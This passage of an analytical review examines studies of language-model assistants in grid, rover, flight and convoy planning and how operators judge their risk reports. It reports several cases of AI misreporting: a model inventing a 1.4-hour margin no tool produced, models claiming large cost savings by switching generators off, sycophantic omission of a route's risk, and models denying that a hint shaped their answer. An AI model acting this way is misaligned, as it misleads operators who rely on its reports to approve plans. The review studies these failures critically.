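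5. The language model writes the answer. It recommends voltage support near bus 117 and advises the user to resolve the 374-megawatt discrepancy before relying on fine margins.

The warning in the last step is useful, but it comes late. The discrepancy is almost 9% of the load, and every later figure depends on the base case. Jin and colleagues describe a power-balance check with a far smaller tolerance. That check should have sent the assistant back to the solver, but in the log the assistant went on to test 186 outages and recommend new equipment.

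A second problem is that the loadings in the log don't match those in the team's main test, in which six language models looked for the most critical lines in the same network. Five of the models listed the same five elements as the log and gave a maximum overload of 137%, while GPT-5 Mini listed a slightly different set and gave 165%. The log shows no overloads, and the highest loading in its detailed checks is about 4.5% of a line's limit. The set-ups may have differed, but Jin and colleagues don't explain the mismatch between the log and the test. They attribute GPT-5 Mini's higher figure to differences in the models' design and training. But a power-flow program returns the same overload for the same outage whichever model calls it, so the models must have requested different calculations or reported the results differently.

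The ranking is also the language model's judgement. In the log, it ranks outages by their effect on voltage, while the main test reports overloads. A fixed formula would at least rank outages the same way every time. Neither ranking includes probabilities, so a line that fails once in a century counts as much as one that fails every winter. An operator who needs a risk estimate still has to add the failure rates.

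### Choosing which outages to test

GridMind's software tests every single outage in one call. In AgentiGrid, the language model decides which outages to simulate. *Integrating Agentic Artificial Intelligence with High-Performance Computing for Grid Planning* (Konjicija and Peleš, 2026) describes a test of AgentiGrid on an artificial 200-bus network, where the model was told to find the most critical lines "ranked by cost increase, voltage violation, or infeasibility". An outage is infeasible if the solver finds no way to run the grid within its limits afterward, which can be a sign of a coming blackout.

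All four models found the most expensive outage, the loss of the line to a nuclear plant, which raised costs by 21.6%. Three found one infeasible outage, Claude Sonnet 4.6 found none, and all four missed a second. Konjicija and Peleš think the models prioritized cost simply because the instruction mentioned it first.

The solver made no mistake here, because nobody gave it the missing line to test. The network has 246 branches, and a plain power-flow run takes about 0.02 seconds. Even if the fuller security calculation takes a hundred times as long, testing every branch would take about eight minutes. Konjicija and Peleš themselves suggest a broader sweep.

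Another of their tests produced something closer to a silent error. They asked the models to cut costs by adjusting generator output on a grid that already ran at its lowest cost, $27,564. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 correctly found no improvement. GLM-5.1 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro switched generators off instead and reported savings of 36.9% and 34.9%. They could save this much because the test case had a lot of spare capacity running, which a grid also relies on when a generator fails.

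Testing every case stops being practical when two lines can fail together. A network with 246 branches has 30,135 pairs, so a person or program has to choose which to test. *PowerAgentBench-SS* (Mylonas, Foti and colleagues, 2026) tests this skill on a smaller network with 1,035 pairs, of which an agent may check only 80. The paper calls a conclusion "false-safe" when an agent treats a dangerous case as secure without a calculation to support it. Its false-safe rate is the share of dangerous pairs that the agent did not both check and report. Each test case has 52 dangerous pairs but room to report only 20, so even a perfect agent would have a false-safe rate of 62%. The rate is therefore useful for comparing agents but doesn't show how safe any of them is.

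### Two drives on Mars

A language model can also propose a plan, which a simulator then checks. NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory used Anthropic's model Claude this way for two drives of the Perseverance rover, on 8 and 10 December 2025. Drivers can't correct the rover's course during a drive because a signal takes about twenty minutes to reach Mars. An earlier rover, Spirit, got stuck in sand in 2009 and never got out.

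According to NASA, Claude worked from orbital images and data on the slope of the ground. The engineers also supplied data and experience from years of driving the rover. Claude identified features such as boulder fields and sand ripples, joined ten-metre segments into a path, criticised and revised its own work, and wrote the commands in the rover's programming language.

The engineers then ran the commands through a simulation with more than 500,000 variables. The two published accounts differ on its purpose. In Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive*, the simulation checked the rover's projected positions and predicted hazards along the route. NASA describes a check that the commands were compatible with the rover's flight software, which would not rule out driving into sand. Neither account gives a probability of getting stuck, and the 500,000 figure counts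 variables rather than simulated drives.

Rover drivers also reviewed the plan and made minor changes. At one point the route ran through a narrow corridor with sand ripples on both sides. The drivers had pictures from the rover's cameras that Claude had not seen, and these showed the ripples more clearly. They divided that part of the route into shorter segments. NASA's statement that the AI used the same imagery and data as human planners therefore can't be quite right, at least for the ground-level pictures.

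This is good but limited evidence for human review. The drivers improved the plan because they had better information, and giving Claude the same pictures might have made the edit unnecessary. But somebody had to notice that the pictures mattered. Nobody knows whether the unedited route would have caused trouble.

The rover drove 210 metres on the first day and 246 on the second. Two successful drives are weak evidence about the failure rate, especially since the rover can steer around obstacles between waypoints by itself. Anthropic, which has an interest in the result, reports that the engineers estimate the method will halve planning time.

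When the simulator is fast, an agent can repeat the check as it revises a plan. *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids* (2026) describes an agent that disconnects a line in a simulated grid, finds excessive voltage at two buses, lowers the generators' settings and runs the power flow again to confirm that no violation remains. Such an agent can fix only the problems that the simulator represents.

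### Routes written by a language model

In FRAMe, a research system for electric air taxis, the language model writes the route itself. Tabrizian, Aziz and colleagues (2026), in *End-to-End LLM Flight Planning*, convert a map of no-fly zones into text and add the operator's preference, such as "Minimize total flight distance." The model, which can consult two earlier routes for the same map, returns a list of coordinates and a reason. A "coach" then uses geometry to test whether the route connects the right points, stays inside the permitted area and avoids every no-fly zone. If the route passes, a second language model judges from a picture of it whether it suits the preference.

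With both the memory and the coach, DeepSeek-R1 wrote valid routes 93.8% of the time, o4-mini 90.7%, o3-mini 88.9% and GPT-5.4 55.6%. The newest model did worst, so a newer model isn't necessarily a safer choice for this job. A*, a standard route-finding algorithm, produced a valid route every time because it only considers permitted steps.

One of the invalid routes shows why the model's explanation cannot replace a check. Asked for the shortest route past four no-fly zones, o4-mini placed a waypoint just south of one zone's corner, which it described as "ensuring the flight path stays clear of all hazardous polygons". The waypoint is south of that corner, but the next leg heads north-east and, going by the published coordinates, passes about four kilometres to the wrong side of the zone's other southern corner. The geometric test caught the error, which a reader of the explanation would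 probably have missed.

Tabrizian and colleagues argue for using the language model because A* ignores preferences. On average, A* passed 1.9 km from the nearest no-fly zone, while the unaided language models kept 3.9 to 5.0 km away. A* also used 18 waypoints, while the language models used three to five. However, this A* searched only for a short path. An engineer could enlarge each no-fly zone by five kilometres or penalize routes that pass close to one, and a language model could translate the operator's preference into that margin or penalty. The comparison does not include this combination, which would keep the guarantee of a valid route.

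FRAMe also has no risk model. It treats hazards as fixed shapes and leaves out weather, other aircraft and battery limits, so a valid route may still be dangerous. Where a solver can already find the route, there is little reason to have a language model write it. The case for using a language model is stronger on Mars, where much of the work is judging terrain from photographs, which no standard formula does.

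### Risk estimates from a language model

Solvers and simulators need inputs, and sometimes nobody has measured them. A language model can always supply a number. Amani, Behesthi and Akhavian (2025), in *Bootstrapped LLM Semantics for Context-Aware Path Planning*, use one to tell a robot how far to stay from objects on a building site. GPT-4o-mini reads a message such as "The workzone is very busy today" and rates the danger of each type of object from 0 to 1, sixteen times over. The software resamples the sixteen ratings 3,000 times with random weights to estimate their spread, takes the CVaR and uses it to make steps near that object more expensive:

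```
cost of a step = distance + γ × Σ λ × CVaR(ratings) × e^(−distance to object)
```

Here λ is the basic strength of the penalty, and γ sets how much the penalties count against distance.

The robot's behaviour changes sensibly with the message. With the "busy" message, the forklift's score was 0.741, and the robot's path was 88 units long and stayed at least 7.5 units from any object. With the "empty" message, the forklift's score fell to 0.376, the path shortened to 71 units, and the closest approach was 4.3 units. A\* without ratings produced a 65-unit path that passed within 0.5 units of an object.

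The formula is the standard one for CVaR, but here it summarizes the distribution of sixteen ratings given in answer to the same question, so the result doesn't measure accidents. If all sixteen ratings are 0.2, the CVaR is 0.2, however dangerous the forklift is. A score of 0.741 is not a probability of 74.1%. Amani and colleagues also chose a setting that averages the highest 90% of the ratings, which is close to a plain mean and gives the tail little extra weight.

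Their test on a real robot used two messages, one saying that a computer station was in use and one saying it was empty. A run counted as a success if the path was consistent with the message, and every run succeeded. This shows that the planner follows what the user says about the room, but not whether the danger scores correspond to collisions or what happens when the user is mistaken about the forklift.

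The nuclear system that Xiao and colleagues built gives the language model a smaller role. Its agents list the forms an accident might take, then the sequence of safety systems in the event tree, and finally the operator's actions. They don't supply probabilities, which avoids invented percentages. But omitting a safety system does as much harm as a wrong number, because a tree without a branch for the containment spray leaves out the cases where the spray fails.

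Xiao and colleagues report accuracy of up to 100%, but that figure comes from the first task, which had three test cases. A system that was right half the time would have a one-in-eight chance of getting all three right. On each of the other two tasks, the best result was six out of seven. In the task that required a list of operator actions, the model sometimes stopped partway through the list, so the evaluation covered only the first step.

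Validating a risk estimate requires comparing it with outcomes. About 5% of the plans with an estimated 5% risk of failure should fail. This comparison is feasible for flight delays, which are common and recorded, but much harder for rare disasters. Even 300 plans in a row without a failure would show only that the failure rate is probably below 1%. Engineers therefore estimate the risk of rare events from the failure records of individual components, whereas a language model's guess has no such records behind it. Where no records exist, the operator can at least test whether the guess matters by checking if the best plan stays the same when the estimate is ten times higher or lower. If it does, the estimate's accuracy is unimportant, but otherwise the decision depends on an unchecked number.

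### Abstaining when predictions disagree

An assistant can also decline to recommend anything when its own estimates conflict. Hammar, Alpcan and Lupu (2026), in *Hallucination-Resistant Security Planning with a Large Language Model*, apply this idea to recovery from cyberattacks. At each step the language model suggests three actions, such as isolating a server or blocking an address, and predicts how much time recovery will still take after each one. The planner scores the agreement between the predictions T₁, T₂ and T₃, whose average is T̄:

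```
consistency = exp( −0.9 × [ (T₁ − T̄)² + (T₂ − T̄)² + (T₃ − T̄)² ] / 3 )
```

If the score is above a threshold, the planner chooses the action with the shortest predicted time. Otherwise it abstains, gets feedback on its preferred action from an expert or a simulated copy of the network, and asks the model for new suggestions.

The experiments used a very strict threshold of 0.9. Hammar and colleagues give predictions of 10, 12 and 11 as an example of similar estimates, but those score 0.55, so the planner would abstain. Even 10, 10 and 11 score only 0.82. If the predictions are whole numbers, the planner acts only when all three are identical.

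Disagreement of this kind also may not indicate an error, because the three predictions are for different actions, and one action may be much better than the others. In that case a correct model would give very different predictions, and the planner would abstain when the choice mattered most. A model that is wrong about the attack in the same way in all three predictions will still pass the check.

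Hammar and colleagues' guarantee covers only cases where the planner's preferred action is what they call hallucinated, meaning that it doesn't reduce the expected time to recovery. They collected 100 sets of suggestions in which this was the case and set the threshold so that the planner would abstain on nearly all of them. For a new set of this kind, the probability that the planner acts anyway is at most 5%. Bayat and Jungers' bound on mistranslation, by contrast, covers all requests.

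Neither guarantee gives the chance that a recommendation the operator receives is bad, because that chance depends on how often the model goes wrong. Suppose the planner acts on 5% of bad choices and a third of good ones. If one choice in ten is bad, about 1.6% of its recommendations will be bad. If half are bad, about 13% will be, even though the guarantee is the same.

It also requires new cases to resemble the calibration set, as Bayat and Jungers' bound does, and to be independent of one another. Attackers change their methods, sometimes to defeat the current defences, so this is a weak assumption in security.

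In tests on 25 recorded incidents, the planner hallucinated 2% of its actions with abstention and 6% without it. Recovery took 12.0 actions on average, compared with 16.2 for the best of three larger models. The planner asked for feedback 2.24 times on average, and about half of those requests were unnecessary. Hammar and colleagues measured recovery in actions rather than minutes, so the results leave out time spent waiting for an expert. They note that a few minutes' delay can let ransomware spread.

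### Who sets the risk limit

Even a perfect risk model can't determine how much risk is acceptable. If nobody states a limit, a model that proposes plans applies its own. In *Improving Decision-Making of Civilian and Military Pilots Under Pressure*, De Morais, Giollo and colleagues gave six imagined situations to 36 professional pilots, 36 people with no flying experience and one small language model, Phi-3-Mini. The table shows how often the pilots, the non-pilots and the model chose the riskier option.

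| Riskier option | Pilots | Lay people | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn off the weather radar | 0% | 22% | chosen |
| Proceed despite a risk of serious failure | 0% | 31% | chosen |
| Hold course through a storm | 0% | 47% | chosen |
| Risk 20 people already rescued to save 30 more | 0% | 18% | chosen |
| Gamble to avoid certain deaths | 100% | 65% | chosen |
| Gamble to save more than a certain number of lives | 43% | 47% | not chosen |

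In the rescue question, the option with the better average outcome has the worse worst case. Going back for the other 30 people has a 50% chance of losing everyone, so it saves 25 on average, while not going back saves 20 for certain. The model chose the better average, and every pilot refused to risk the people already on board. But all of the pilots gambled when the question was about deaths that were certain. De Morais and colleagues think that pilots treat some hazards as forbidden and don't weigh them against benefits, which makes those hazards equivalent to hard constraints in a solver.

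The study is thin evidence about language models in general because it tested one small model and treated it as a single case. De Morais and colleagues report a p-value below 0.005 for the difference between the pilots and the model on the three flying questions, but comparing one answer with 36 others can't give a p-value below 1/37, or 0.027.

*Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (Sun, Min and colleagues, 2026) tested larger models more thoroughly. Six models and 100 people steered a simulated drone in wind, assigned priorities to patients and invested money. Each first rated the danger from 0 to 100 and then chose what to do, which let the researchers separate misjudging a risk from being willing to take it. The models' attitudes clustered near the human average, so Phi-3-Mini's recklessness is not typical of these larger models. Five of the six ranked in the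 same order, from most cautious to boldest, in all three tasks. The sixth, Grok 4, was the boldest with the drone and the most cautious in the other two tasks.

The average participant's attitude to risk may not suit an airline or a hospital. Because models differ in how much risk they accept, an organisation could also unintentionally change how much risk its plans carry by switching models. A written limit that the solver enforces prevents most of this. The model can still affect a plan's risk through how it interprets words like "low" and through rankings such as GridMind's.

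The operator knows what is at stake that day, which is a reason to let them set the limit. The argument for having the organisation set it is that risk accumulates over many plans. Accepting a 2% chance of failure is reasonable for one convoy, but if fifty convoys each run that risk independently, the chance of at least one failure is 64%. The organisation can set a ceiling that accounts for all fifty and let the officer choose a stricter limit for a particular trip. Whoever sets the limit should do so before the assistant shows anyone a plan, because people can easily accept a 6% risk once they have seen a faster route that carries it.

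## Reporting the plan and its risk to the operator

Operators usually read a language model's account of a solver's output rather than the output itself, so they approve a plan as the model describes it. Even when the calculation is right, that account can include a number that no tool produced or leave out a drawback of the plan the operator already favours.

### A planning assistant for a lunar rover

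In *Large Language Model Explainability for Planning Lunar Rover Trajectories under Uncertainty*, Ho, Adang and colleagues (2026) tested such accounts with an assistant for scientists planning a rover's work near one of the Moon's poles. They modelled the task on NASA's VIPER mission, which looks for ice. The rover has 24 hours in one area. It must drill at three sites, prospect (drive with its instruments running) for at least 190 metres and reach an exit point. Each drilling takes 5.5 hours, so the three leave about 7.5 hours for everything else. Driving speed is uncertain and depends on direction, because the low sun interferes with the rover's cameras.

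Conventional software makes the plan. It picks ten candidate drill sites from a map, favouring places where the scientific value is high or very uncertain. It compares all 720 ways of visiting three of the ten and keeps the fastest feasible one. It then settles the route with Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates many sequences of stops and concentrates on the promising ones. Finally, it fills spare time with prospecting detours, counting time as spare only if at least 90% of simulated drives leave it free.

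The language model doesn't change the planner's decisions. It has tools that rerun the planner with changes such as a later start, an extra stop or a fixed order of sites. Another tool simulates the current plan many times. The model can also look up mission documents, the planner's code and its results, each tied to a specific version of a file. Its instructions require every factual claim to come from a tool's result or the user's question. They also ban terms such as "reward function" that scientists outside the planning team wouldn't use.

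The researchers wrote 115 questions about alternative plans, the chance of finishing on time and the contents of the documents. Some were deliberately vague, such as "is it safe?", or impossible to answer. They asked four versions of the assistant each question four times, and all four versions used GPT-5.4.

| Version | What it had besides the question | Faithfulness | Correctly answered, asked or refused | Used the right tools and settings |
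|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | Nothing | 26.7% | 78.0% | – |
| Closed-book | Instructions | 56.1% | 33.7% | – |
| No retrieval | Instructions and tools | 72.6% | 50.0% | 20.9% |
| Full | Instructions, tools, documents and data | 90.9% | 79.1% | 46.8% |

Faithfulness rose by 64 percentage points from the first version to the last, but the first version had no information about the plan, so it could hardly have scored well. The rise from 72.6% to 90.9% is more informative because it shows what the documents and data added. For choosing whether to answer, ask or refuse, the full version scored 79.1%, only slightly above the zero-shot version's 78.0%. The zero-shot version almost always answered, and it scored that high because most of the questions called for an answer.

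The 46.8% is the share of questions on which the assistant made every tool call an expert would have made, with every setting correct. Ho and colleagues point out that the assistant could sometimes reach the right answer another way. It could also give a faithful answer about the wrong plan. For example, if a scientist asks about starting 12 hours later, the assistant might report the finishing time of the current plan. That number came from a tool, so the statement can pass a faithfulness check and still be a silent error.

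The assistant answered questions about amounts more reliably than questions about reasons. It gave the same correct figure whether it was asked for the remaining "buffer", "slack" or "margin". But when the researchers asked in several ways how the planner weighs ice concentration against uncertainty, it gave the correct formula for some wordings and wrongly described uncertainty as a tie-breaker for others. Its unfaithful answers concerned features of the planner that the documents didn't explain, such as tacking, the zigzag the rover uses to drive towards the sun. An operator who doubts a plan will often ask for this kind of explanation.

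### The invented 1.4 hours

A second model, Claude Opus 4.8, produced the most instructive failure when asked, "How much margin do we have under the 24-hour budget?" GPT-5.4 replied that the plan finishes in 20.15 hours, which leaves 3.85 hours for prospecting. Opus added a breakdown by segment in which the third drilling segment contributed the largest share of the buffer, 1.4 hours, although no tool had returned that number.

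A scientist who checked the 3.85 hours would find it correct and might then trust the rest. The 1.4 hours looks plausible because it is precise and smaller than the total. But if the third drilling ran an hour late, a scientist relying on the 1.4 hours might wrongly conclude that the schedule for that segment still held. Software could catch this error by searching the tools' output for each number in the answer. It would have to allow for simple arithmetic, since 3.85 is 24 minus 20.15.

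How often Opus does this is unknown. The study gives its faithfulness as 65.3%, but the judge that produced the score was GPT-5.4, and that judge failed its own test. The researchers labelled a sample of 50 answers by hand and compared their labels with each judge's, using Cohen's kappa:

```
kappa = (agreement − agreement expected by chance)
        / (1 − agreement expected by chance)
```

GPT-5.4 agreed with the human labels 50.0% of the time, slightly less than the 54% or so expected by chance, which gives a kappa of −0.095. Ho and colleagues had decided in advance to reject any judge with a kappa below 0.6, but they still use the 65.3% to argue that Opus is less faithful than GPT-5.4. The invented 1.4 hours is better evidence because they found it by reading the answers.

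Opus, the judge behind the 90.9% figure, reached a kappa of 0.621, which only just passes. With so few labels, the true value could be anywhere from about 0.3 to 0.9. No science team used the assistant, which is a larger gap in the evidence. The study measures whether the assistant's answers match the planner's output, so it doesn't show whether a scientist would notice an invented detail or choose a better plan.

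### What a 99.5% success rate supports

The researchers also simulated the rover's plan 200 times with varying speeds, and all but one of the runs (99.5%) finished within 24 hours. An assistant that says the plan is "99.5% likely to finish on time" accurately reports the tool's result, but 200 runs are too few to justify that precision.

The usual standard-error formula works badly with a single failure. It gives a 95% range for the failure rate of −0.5% to 1.5%, and a negative rate is impossible. A better method finds the highest failure rate p that could still plausibly produce so few failures:

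```
(1 − p)^200 + 200 × p × (1 − p)^199 = 0.025      so p ≈ 2.75%
```

The left side is the chance of seeing one failure or none. If the true failure rate were 2.75%, a set of 200 runs would have so few failures only one time in forty. The full 95% interval for the rate is about 0.01% to 2.8%. Over ten such areas, a failure rate of 0.5% gives a 5% chance of at least one overrun, and a rate of 2.75% gives a 24% chance. Fifty failures in 10,000 runs would narrow the interval to roughly 0.4% to 0.7%.

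As with the simulated storms, more runs would not correct a wrong assumption about drilling time. The simulator varies the rover's speed but appears to set every drilling at exactly 5.5 hours. If each of the three drillings took 77 minutes longer, the delays would use up the whole 3.85-hour margin.

It is also unclear which plan the 99.5% describes. The 200 runs appear to use the route before the planner adds detours, since the 20.15 hours exclude prospecting. The planner then uses spare time for detours as long as 90% of drives would still finish on time, so up to about one drive in ten could be late. A scientist who saw "99.5%" beside the final route could be seeing the figure for an easier route.

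### Putting probabilities into words

Many people would rather read "unlikely" than "1.5%", and language models write such words fluently. Sherman Kent, a CIA analyst, studied how readers of intelligence reports understood the same word differently. He proposed a fixed range of probabilities for each word. *Uncertain Machine Ethical Decisions Using Hypothetical Retrospection* (2023) reproduces his ranges, in which "almost certain" means 93%, give or take 6 points, and "probable" means 75%, give or take 12.

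Even a fixed scale of probability words can hide a difference between plans that matters to the operator. In the convoy example, route A has a 94% chance of success and route B has 98.5%. Both are "almost certain" to succeed on Kent's scale, but A is four times as likely to fail. Such words work better for forecasts in the middle of the probability range than for plans that all have small failure rates.

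Language models and people also attach different probabilities to some words. Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, asked 19 models what probability each of eleven expressions conveys. The models ranked the expressions in the same order as people do, but most gave "unlikely" and "improbable" higher values than people did in older surveys. For "possible", the models averaged about 51% and people about 37%. A reader told by a model that failure is "unlikely" may therefore picture a smaller risk than the model meant.

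Petridis and colleagues also had each model turn a number into a word and then, in a separate query, turn the word back into a number. The average error was 4.5 percentage points for GPT-5.5, 15.0 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 26.8 for GPT-5.4 nano. Answering 50% every time would have given an average error of 25 points. Even GPT-5.5's error is as large as the difference in risk between routes A and B, though errors may be smaller near the ends of the scale.

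These tests used words in isolation. In *An Evaluation of Estimative Uncertainty in Large Language Models*, Tang, Shen and Kejriwal (2024) had GPT-4 describe actual data. They gave it, for example, twenty measured heights and asked how likely the next one was to fall below 99. Its choices were better than random but often inconsistent.

A model's statements about its own certainty can also mislead an operator. Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, estimated how often GPT-4o's answers to science questions were right when it used a given phrase. The estimate for "almost certain" was 68%, while people take the phrase to mean about 92%. Some of the other estimates look unreliable, such as exactly zero for "likely", probably because the model seldom used the word. GPT-4o is also an old model, but the result still supports taking risk figures from a tool rather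 than from the model's wording.

The simplest remedy is to print the probability as a number. If an organisation also wants words, ordinary software can look them up in a fixed table, so that the same probability always gets the same word.

### Long and confident answers

Opus's invented detail also made its answer longer, and length by itself makes answers more convincing. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, had 301 people read answers from language models and estimate the chance that each was right. Readers trusted answers with long explanations more than those with short ones, and trusted answers with only a statement of confidence least. The extra text didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Given one right and one wrong answer, they would have rated the right one higher 54% of the time with long explanations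 and 57% of the time with no explanation. Guessing would give 50%.

Readers also gave higher estimates when an answer began "I am sure" than when it began "I am somewhat sure", and gave the lowest when it began "I am not sure". These phrases can be useful if they are accurate. When Steyvers and colleagues kept only the cases where the wording matched the model's internal probability of being right, readers' estimates came closer to the truth. However, they selected those cases from existing data and did not test the matched wording on new readers. Most participants also knew little about the subjects, whereas a dispatcher who knows the route could judge an explanation on its content, at least when there is time.

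Marking the uncertain parts of an answer can lead people to rely on it too much. In an experiment reported in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), marking uncertainty on individual words made people agree with the AI more without making them better at finding its errors. Marking it on the relations between parts of an answer led people to click fewer links and run fewer searches. They seem to have treated the markings as a substitute for checking. A range beside a risk figure could have the same effect if operators take it to cover every source of error.

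### Agreeing with the operator's preferred plan

Suppose the officer types, "I'd like to take route A. Is that all right?" Language models tend to go along with what a user seems to want, which researchers call sycophancy. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) lists several forms, including leaving out awkward concerns and matching the user's level of confidence. The assistant might reply, "Route A arrives with an hour to spare," and leave out the 6% risk. A faithfulness score would not reveal the omission.

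In *Beyond the Sycophancy Score*, Yang, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2026) tested when models give in by asking eight models 200 questions neutrally, then pressing a particular answer for three turns. On logic puzzles, where the pressed answer was wrong, models gave in more often when it was harder to refute. They ended up adopting it in 6.4% of conversations when one clue was enough to refute it, and in 48.0% when the refutation needed 12 or 16 clues. On personal choices, which have no correct answer, they endorsed the user's choice in 77.0% of conversations.

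Those models ran with reasoning off. With reasoning at maximum, the two models the researchers retested never gave in on the puzzles. On personal choices, Claude Sonnet 5's endorsement rate fell from 44.2% to 25.2%, while GPT-5.6 Luna's barely changed from about 90%.

This suggests that an assistant with a risk model will stand by "route A has a 6% chance of failure" under pressure, since it can check the figure with one call to that model. It may be more easily swayed on whether A is worth the extra risk, because no tool can settle that. The study is only loosely comparable, since its personal choices concerned wellbeing and its models had no tools or special instructions. Another result is easier to apply. In 84% of the conversations that ended in agreement, the model switched after the first push, and emotional appeals or bad arguments worked no better than plain repetition. Yang and colleagues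 therefore advise users to ask for a comparison without saying which option they prefer.

The way an operator asks for help can also lead a model to leave out warnings. Okumura (2026), in *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution*, gave four models weak evidence about the benefits of AI in companies. In one case, a firm wrote reports 40% faster after adopting AI, but it had also changed its procedures. The models gave a specific reason for doubt in 91.7% to 100% of their answers when asked to examine the evidence for causation, but in only 6.7% to 18.3% when asked for management advice on the same evidence. When the request took action for granted, only one answer in 200 gave such a reason.

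The first request mentioned causation outright, which explains part of the gap. But the models could identify the problem, because when one follow-up sentence asked them to reconsider the causal relationships, they supplied the missing caution in 71.4% to 100% of cases. The officer's equivalent request would be "How do I present route A at the briefing?", which invites arguments for A. A system could automatically follow such a request with a question about what might go wrong.

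Asking the assistant whether the officer's preference influenced its recommendation is a poor check. *Correction or Manipulation?* (2026) cites studies in which models' explanations did not mention that the user had favoured an answer, and in which models denied using a hint when asked. The officer could check more reliably by submitting the request again without the preference and comparing the two recommendations.

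Planning conversations are also long, which seems to make models more likely to agree with the operator. In *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026), adding turns and rounds of feedback increased sycophancy, and accuracy under false pressure fell by 6.3 percentage points on average. The choice of model also matters. In *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy*, Ozturk Birim, Marozzo and Kazancoglu (2026) gave four models flawed instructions from managers, and some objected while others complied.

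It is less clear whether any of this leads people to worse decisions. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) had 1,500 people make economic choices across 30 tasks, such as dividing an investment. Participants first said which way they were leaning, and some then discussed the choice with an AI. The AI was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if it supported the person's leaning. Yet among people who had leaned in opposite directions, those who chatted with the AI ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than those who did not. Accuracy also improved slightly on tasks with a correct answer. Of 249 researchers asked to predict the outcome, 82.3% expected people to move further apart.

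Conlon and Schwardmann think that users extract the information from such advice and discount the flattery. A version instructed to agree more brought people's opinions together less, but still didn't push them apart. Opinions also moved closer when the AI gave more opposing arguments and more facts. These results are good evidence against assuming that a biased assistant is worse than none, but the bias could still do harm in a convoy plan, where the one argument the assistant leaves out may be the 6% risk.

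### What the report should contain

For the convoy, an adequate report could be this short. The simulation counts, the date and the unmodelled hazards are invented.

```
Request:       "Get them there before dark and keep the risk low."
Understood as: arrive within 3.0 hours; chance of failure at most 2%
               (assumed, no figure given); then take the fastest route
Plan:          route B, 2.6 hours
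Risk:          1.5% (150 failures in 10,000 simulated trips;
               sampling range 1.3% to 1.7%)
Runner-up:     route A, 2.0 hours, 6% risk
Sources:       times from the road database, updated 4 May; risks from
               the convoy risk model; 2% limit from the assistant
Not modelled:  vehicle breakdowns; road damage since 4 May
```

The assistant first states the problem as it understands it and marks the 2% as a guess, so that the officer can correct it. In the risk line, it gives the number of failures and runs, so that nobody mistakes one failure in 200 runs for a precise estimate of 0.5%. It also states that the range covers only sampling error.

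Giving a source for each number would have exposed the invented 1.4 hours, as long as software filled in the sources, because a language model that can invent a figure can also invent its source. Ordinary software can also produce most of the report by copying the plan, times and risks directly from the tools. The language model can then answer questions about them.

The runner-up should be the plan that would rank first if the most doubtful assumption, here the 2% limit, changed. The assistant should show it even when the officer has already named a favourite, since that is when an assistant is most likely to leave the alternative out. Having the assistant also set out the arguments for and against each plan would need separate testing with operators.

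The last line is the hardest to automate because a tool's output doesn't list what the tool leaves out. A language model can suggest what is missing, but it may miss the important omissions or list so many that nobody reads them. The people who built the risk model know that it assumes, for example, that nothing breaks down or that every drilling takes exactly 5.5 hours. They can list these assumptions once, and software can attach the relevant ones to every plan.

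## When operators accept wrong advice

Even a complete and honest report protects the convoy only if the officer notices when the plan is wrong. Researchers test this by mixing wrong advice with right advice and measuring how often people accept each kind. Both rates matter because a person who approves everything also accepts all the right advice. An explanation that raises both rates equally makes people more trusting but no better at telling right advice from wrong.

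### Answers that people cannot check

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, asked 125 high-school graduates to judge answers to problems that were too hard for most of them to solve. The mathematics, physics and chemistry problems came from the entrance exam for India's leading engineering colleges, and a language model, DeepSeek R1, supplied the answers. Each person judged four right answers and four wrong ones, and earned 25 cents for every correct judgement.

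The participants were in five groups of 25. The first group saw only the answer. The second also saw the reasoning trace, the text the model writes before it answers, and the third saw a summary of that trace. The fourth read an explanation, written afterwards by another model, that argued for the answer. The fifth read arguments both for and against it.

The paper gives each group's precision, the share of accepted answers that were right, and its recall, the share of right answers that people accepted. Since half the answers were wrong, these two figures also give the share of wrong answers that people accepted:

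```
wrong answers accepted = recall × (1 / precision − 1)

no explanation:  60.9% × (1 / 0.533 − 1) = 53%
```

| What people saw with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 53% |
| Argument for the answer | 75% | 58% |
| Reasoning trace | 76% | 55% |
| Summary of the trace | 65% | 52% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% |

Palod and colleagues also counted the accepted wrong answers directly, and their figures differ from these by about a point at most. By the direct count, a one-sided explanation raised acceptance of right answers by 14 points and of wrong answers by only 4. A trace raised acceptance of right answers by 15 points and left acceptance of wrong ones unchanged at 54%. If anything, both helped people a little, so the results are weak support for Palod and colleagues' conclusion that traces and one-sided explanations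 are "persuasive but not informative".

The groups are also too small to support a firm conclusion. Each percentage is based on about a hundred judgements and has a margin of error of about ten points either way. The statistical tests compare each group only with the one that read arguments for and against, so none compares people who read traces with people who saw only the answer. Two of the twelve tests of people's judgements give p-values below the usual threshold of 0.05, but neither result would remain significant after a standard correction for running twelve tests. People who read both sides judged more accurately than people who saw only the answer (p = 0.032), and they accepted fewer wrong answers than people who read a one-sided explanation (p = 0.017). People who read both sides and people who saw only the answer also differed in how many wrong answers they accepted, but that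 difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.156).

The experiment therefore gives some reason to prefer two-sided explanations to one-sided ones, but no good reason to omit explanations. No explanation helped much, since even people who read both sides accepted nearly half of the wrong answers. Participants' ratings were also a poor guide to quality, because the one-sided explanation was most often rated helpful, in 83% of cases, although the group that read it accepted the most wrong answers.

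Knowing the subject seems to have mattered more than seeing an explanation. Before seeing each answer, participants said whether they could solve the problem. Among those who saw no explanation, people who said they knew the answer judged the model's answers correctly 80% of the time. People who said they might solve it with more time, and people who said they could not solve it, were right only 47% of the time. These subgroups are small and people sorted themselves into them, but the 33-point gap is far larger than the 7-point gap between the most accurate groups and the group with no explanation.

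### Plans that people can check

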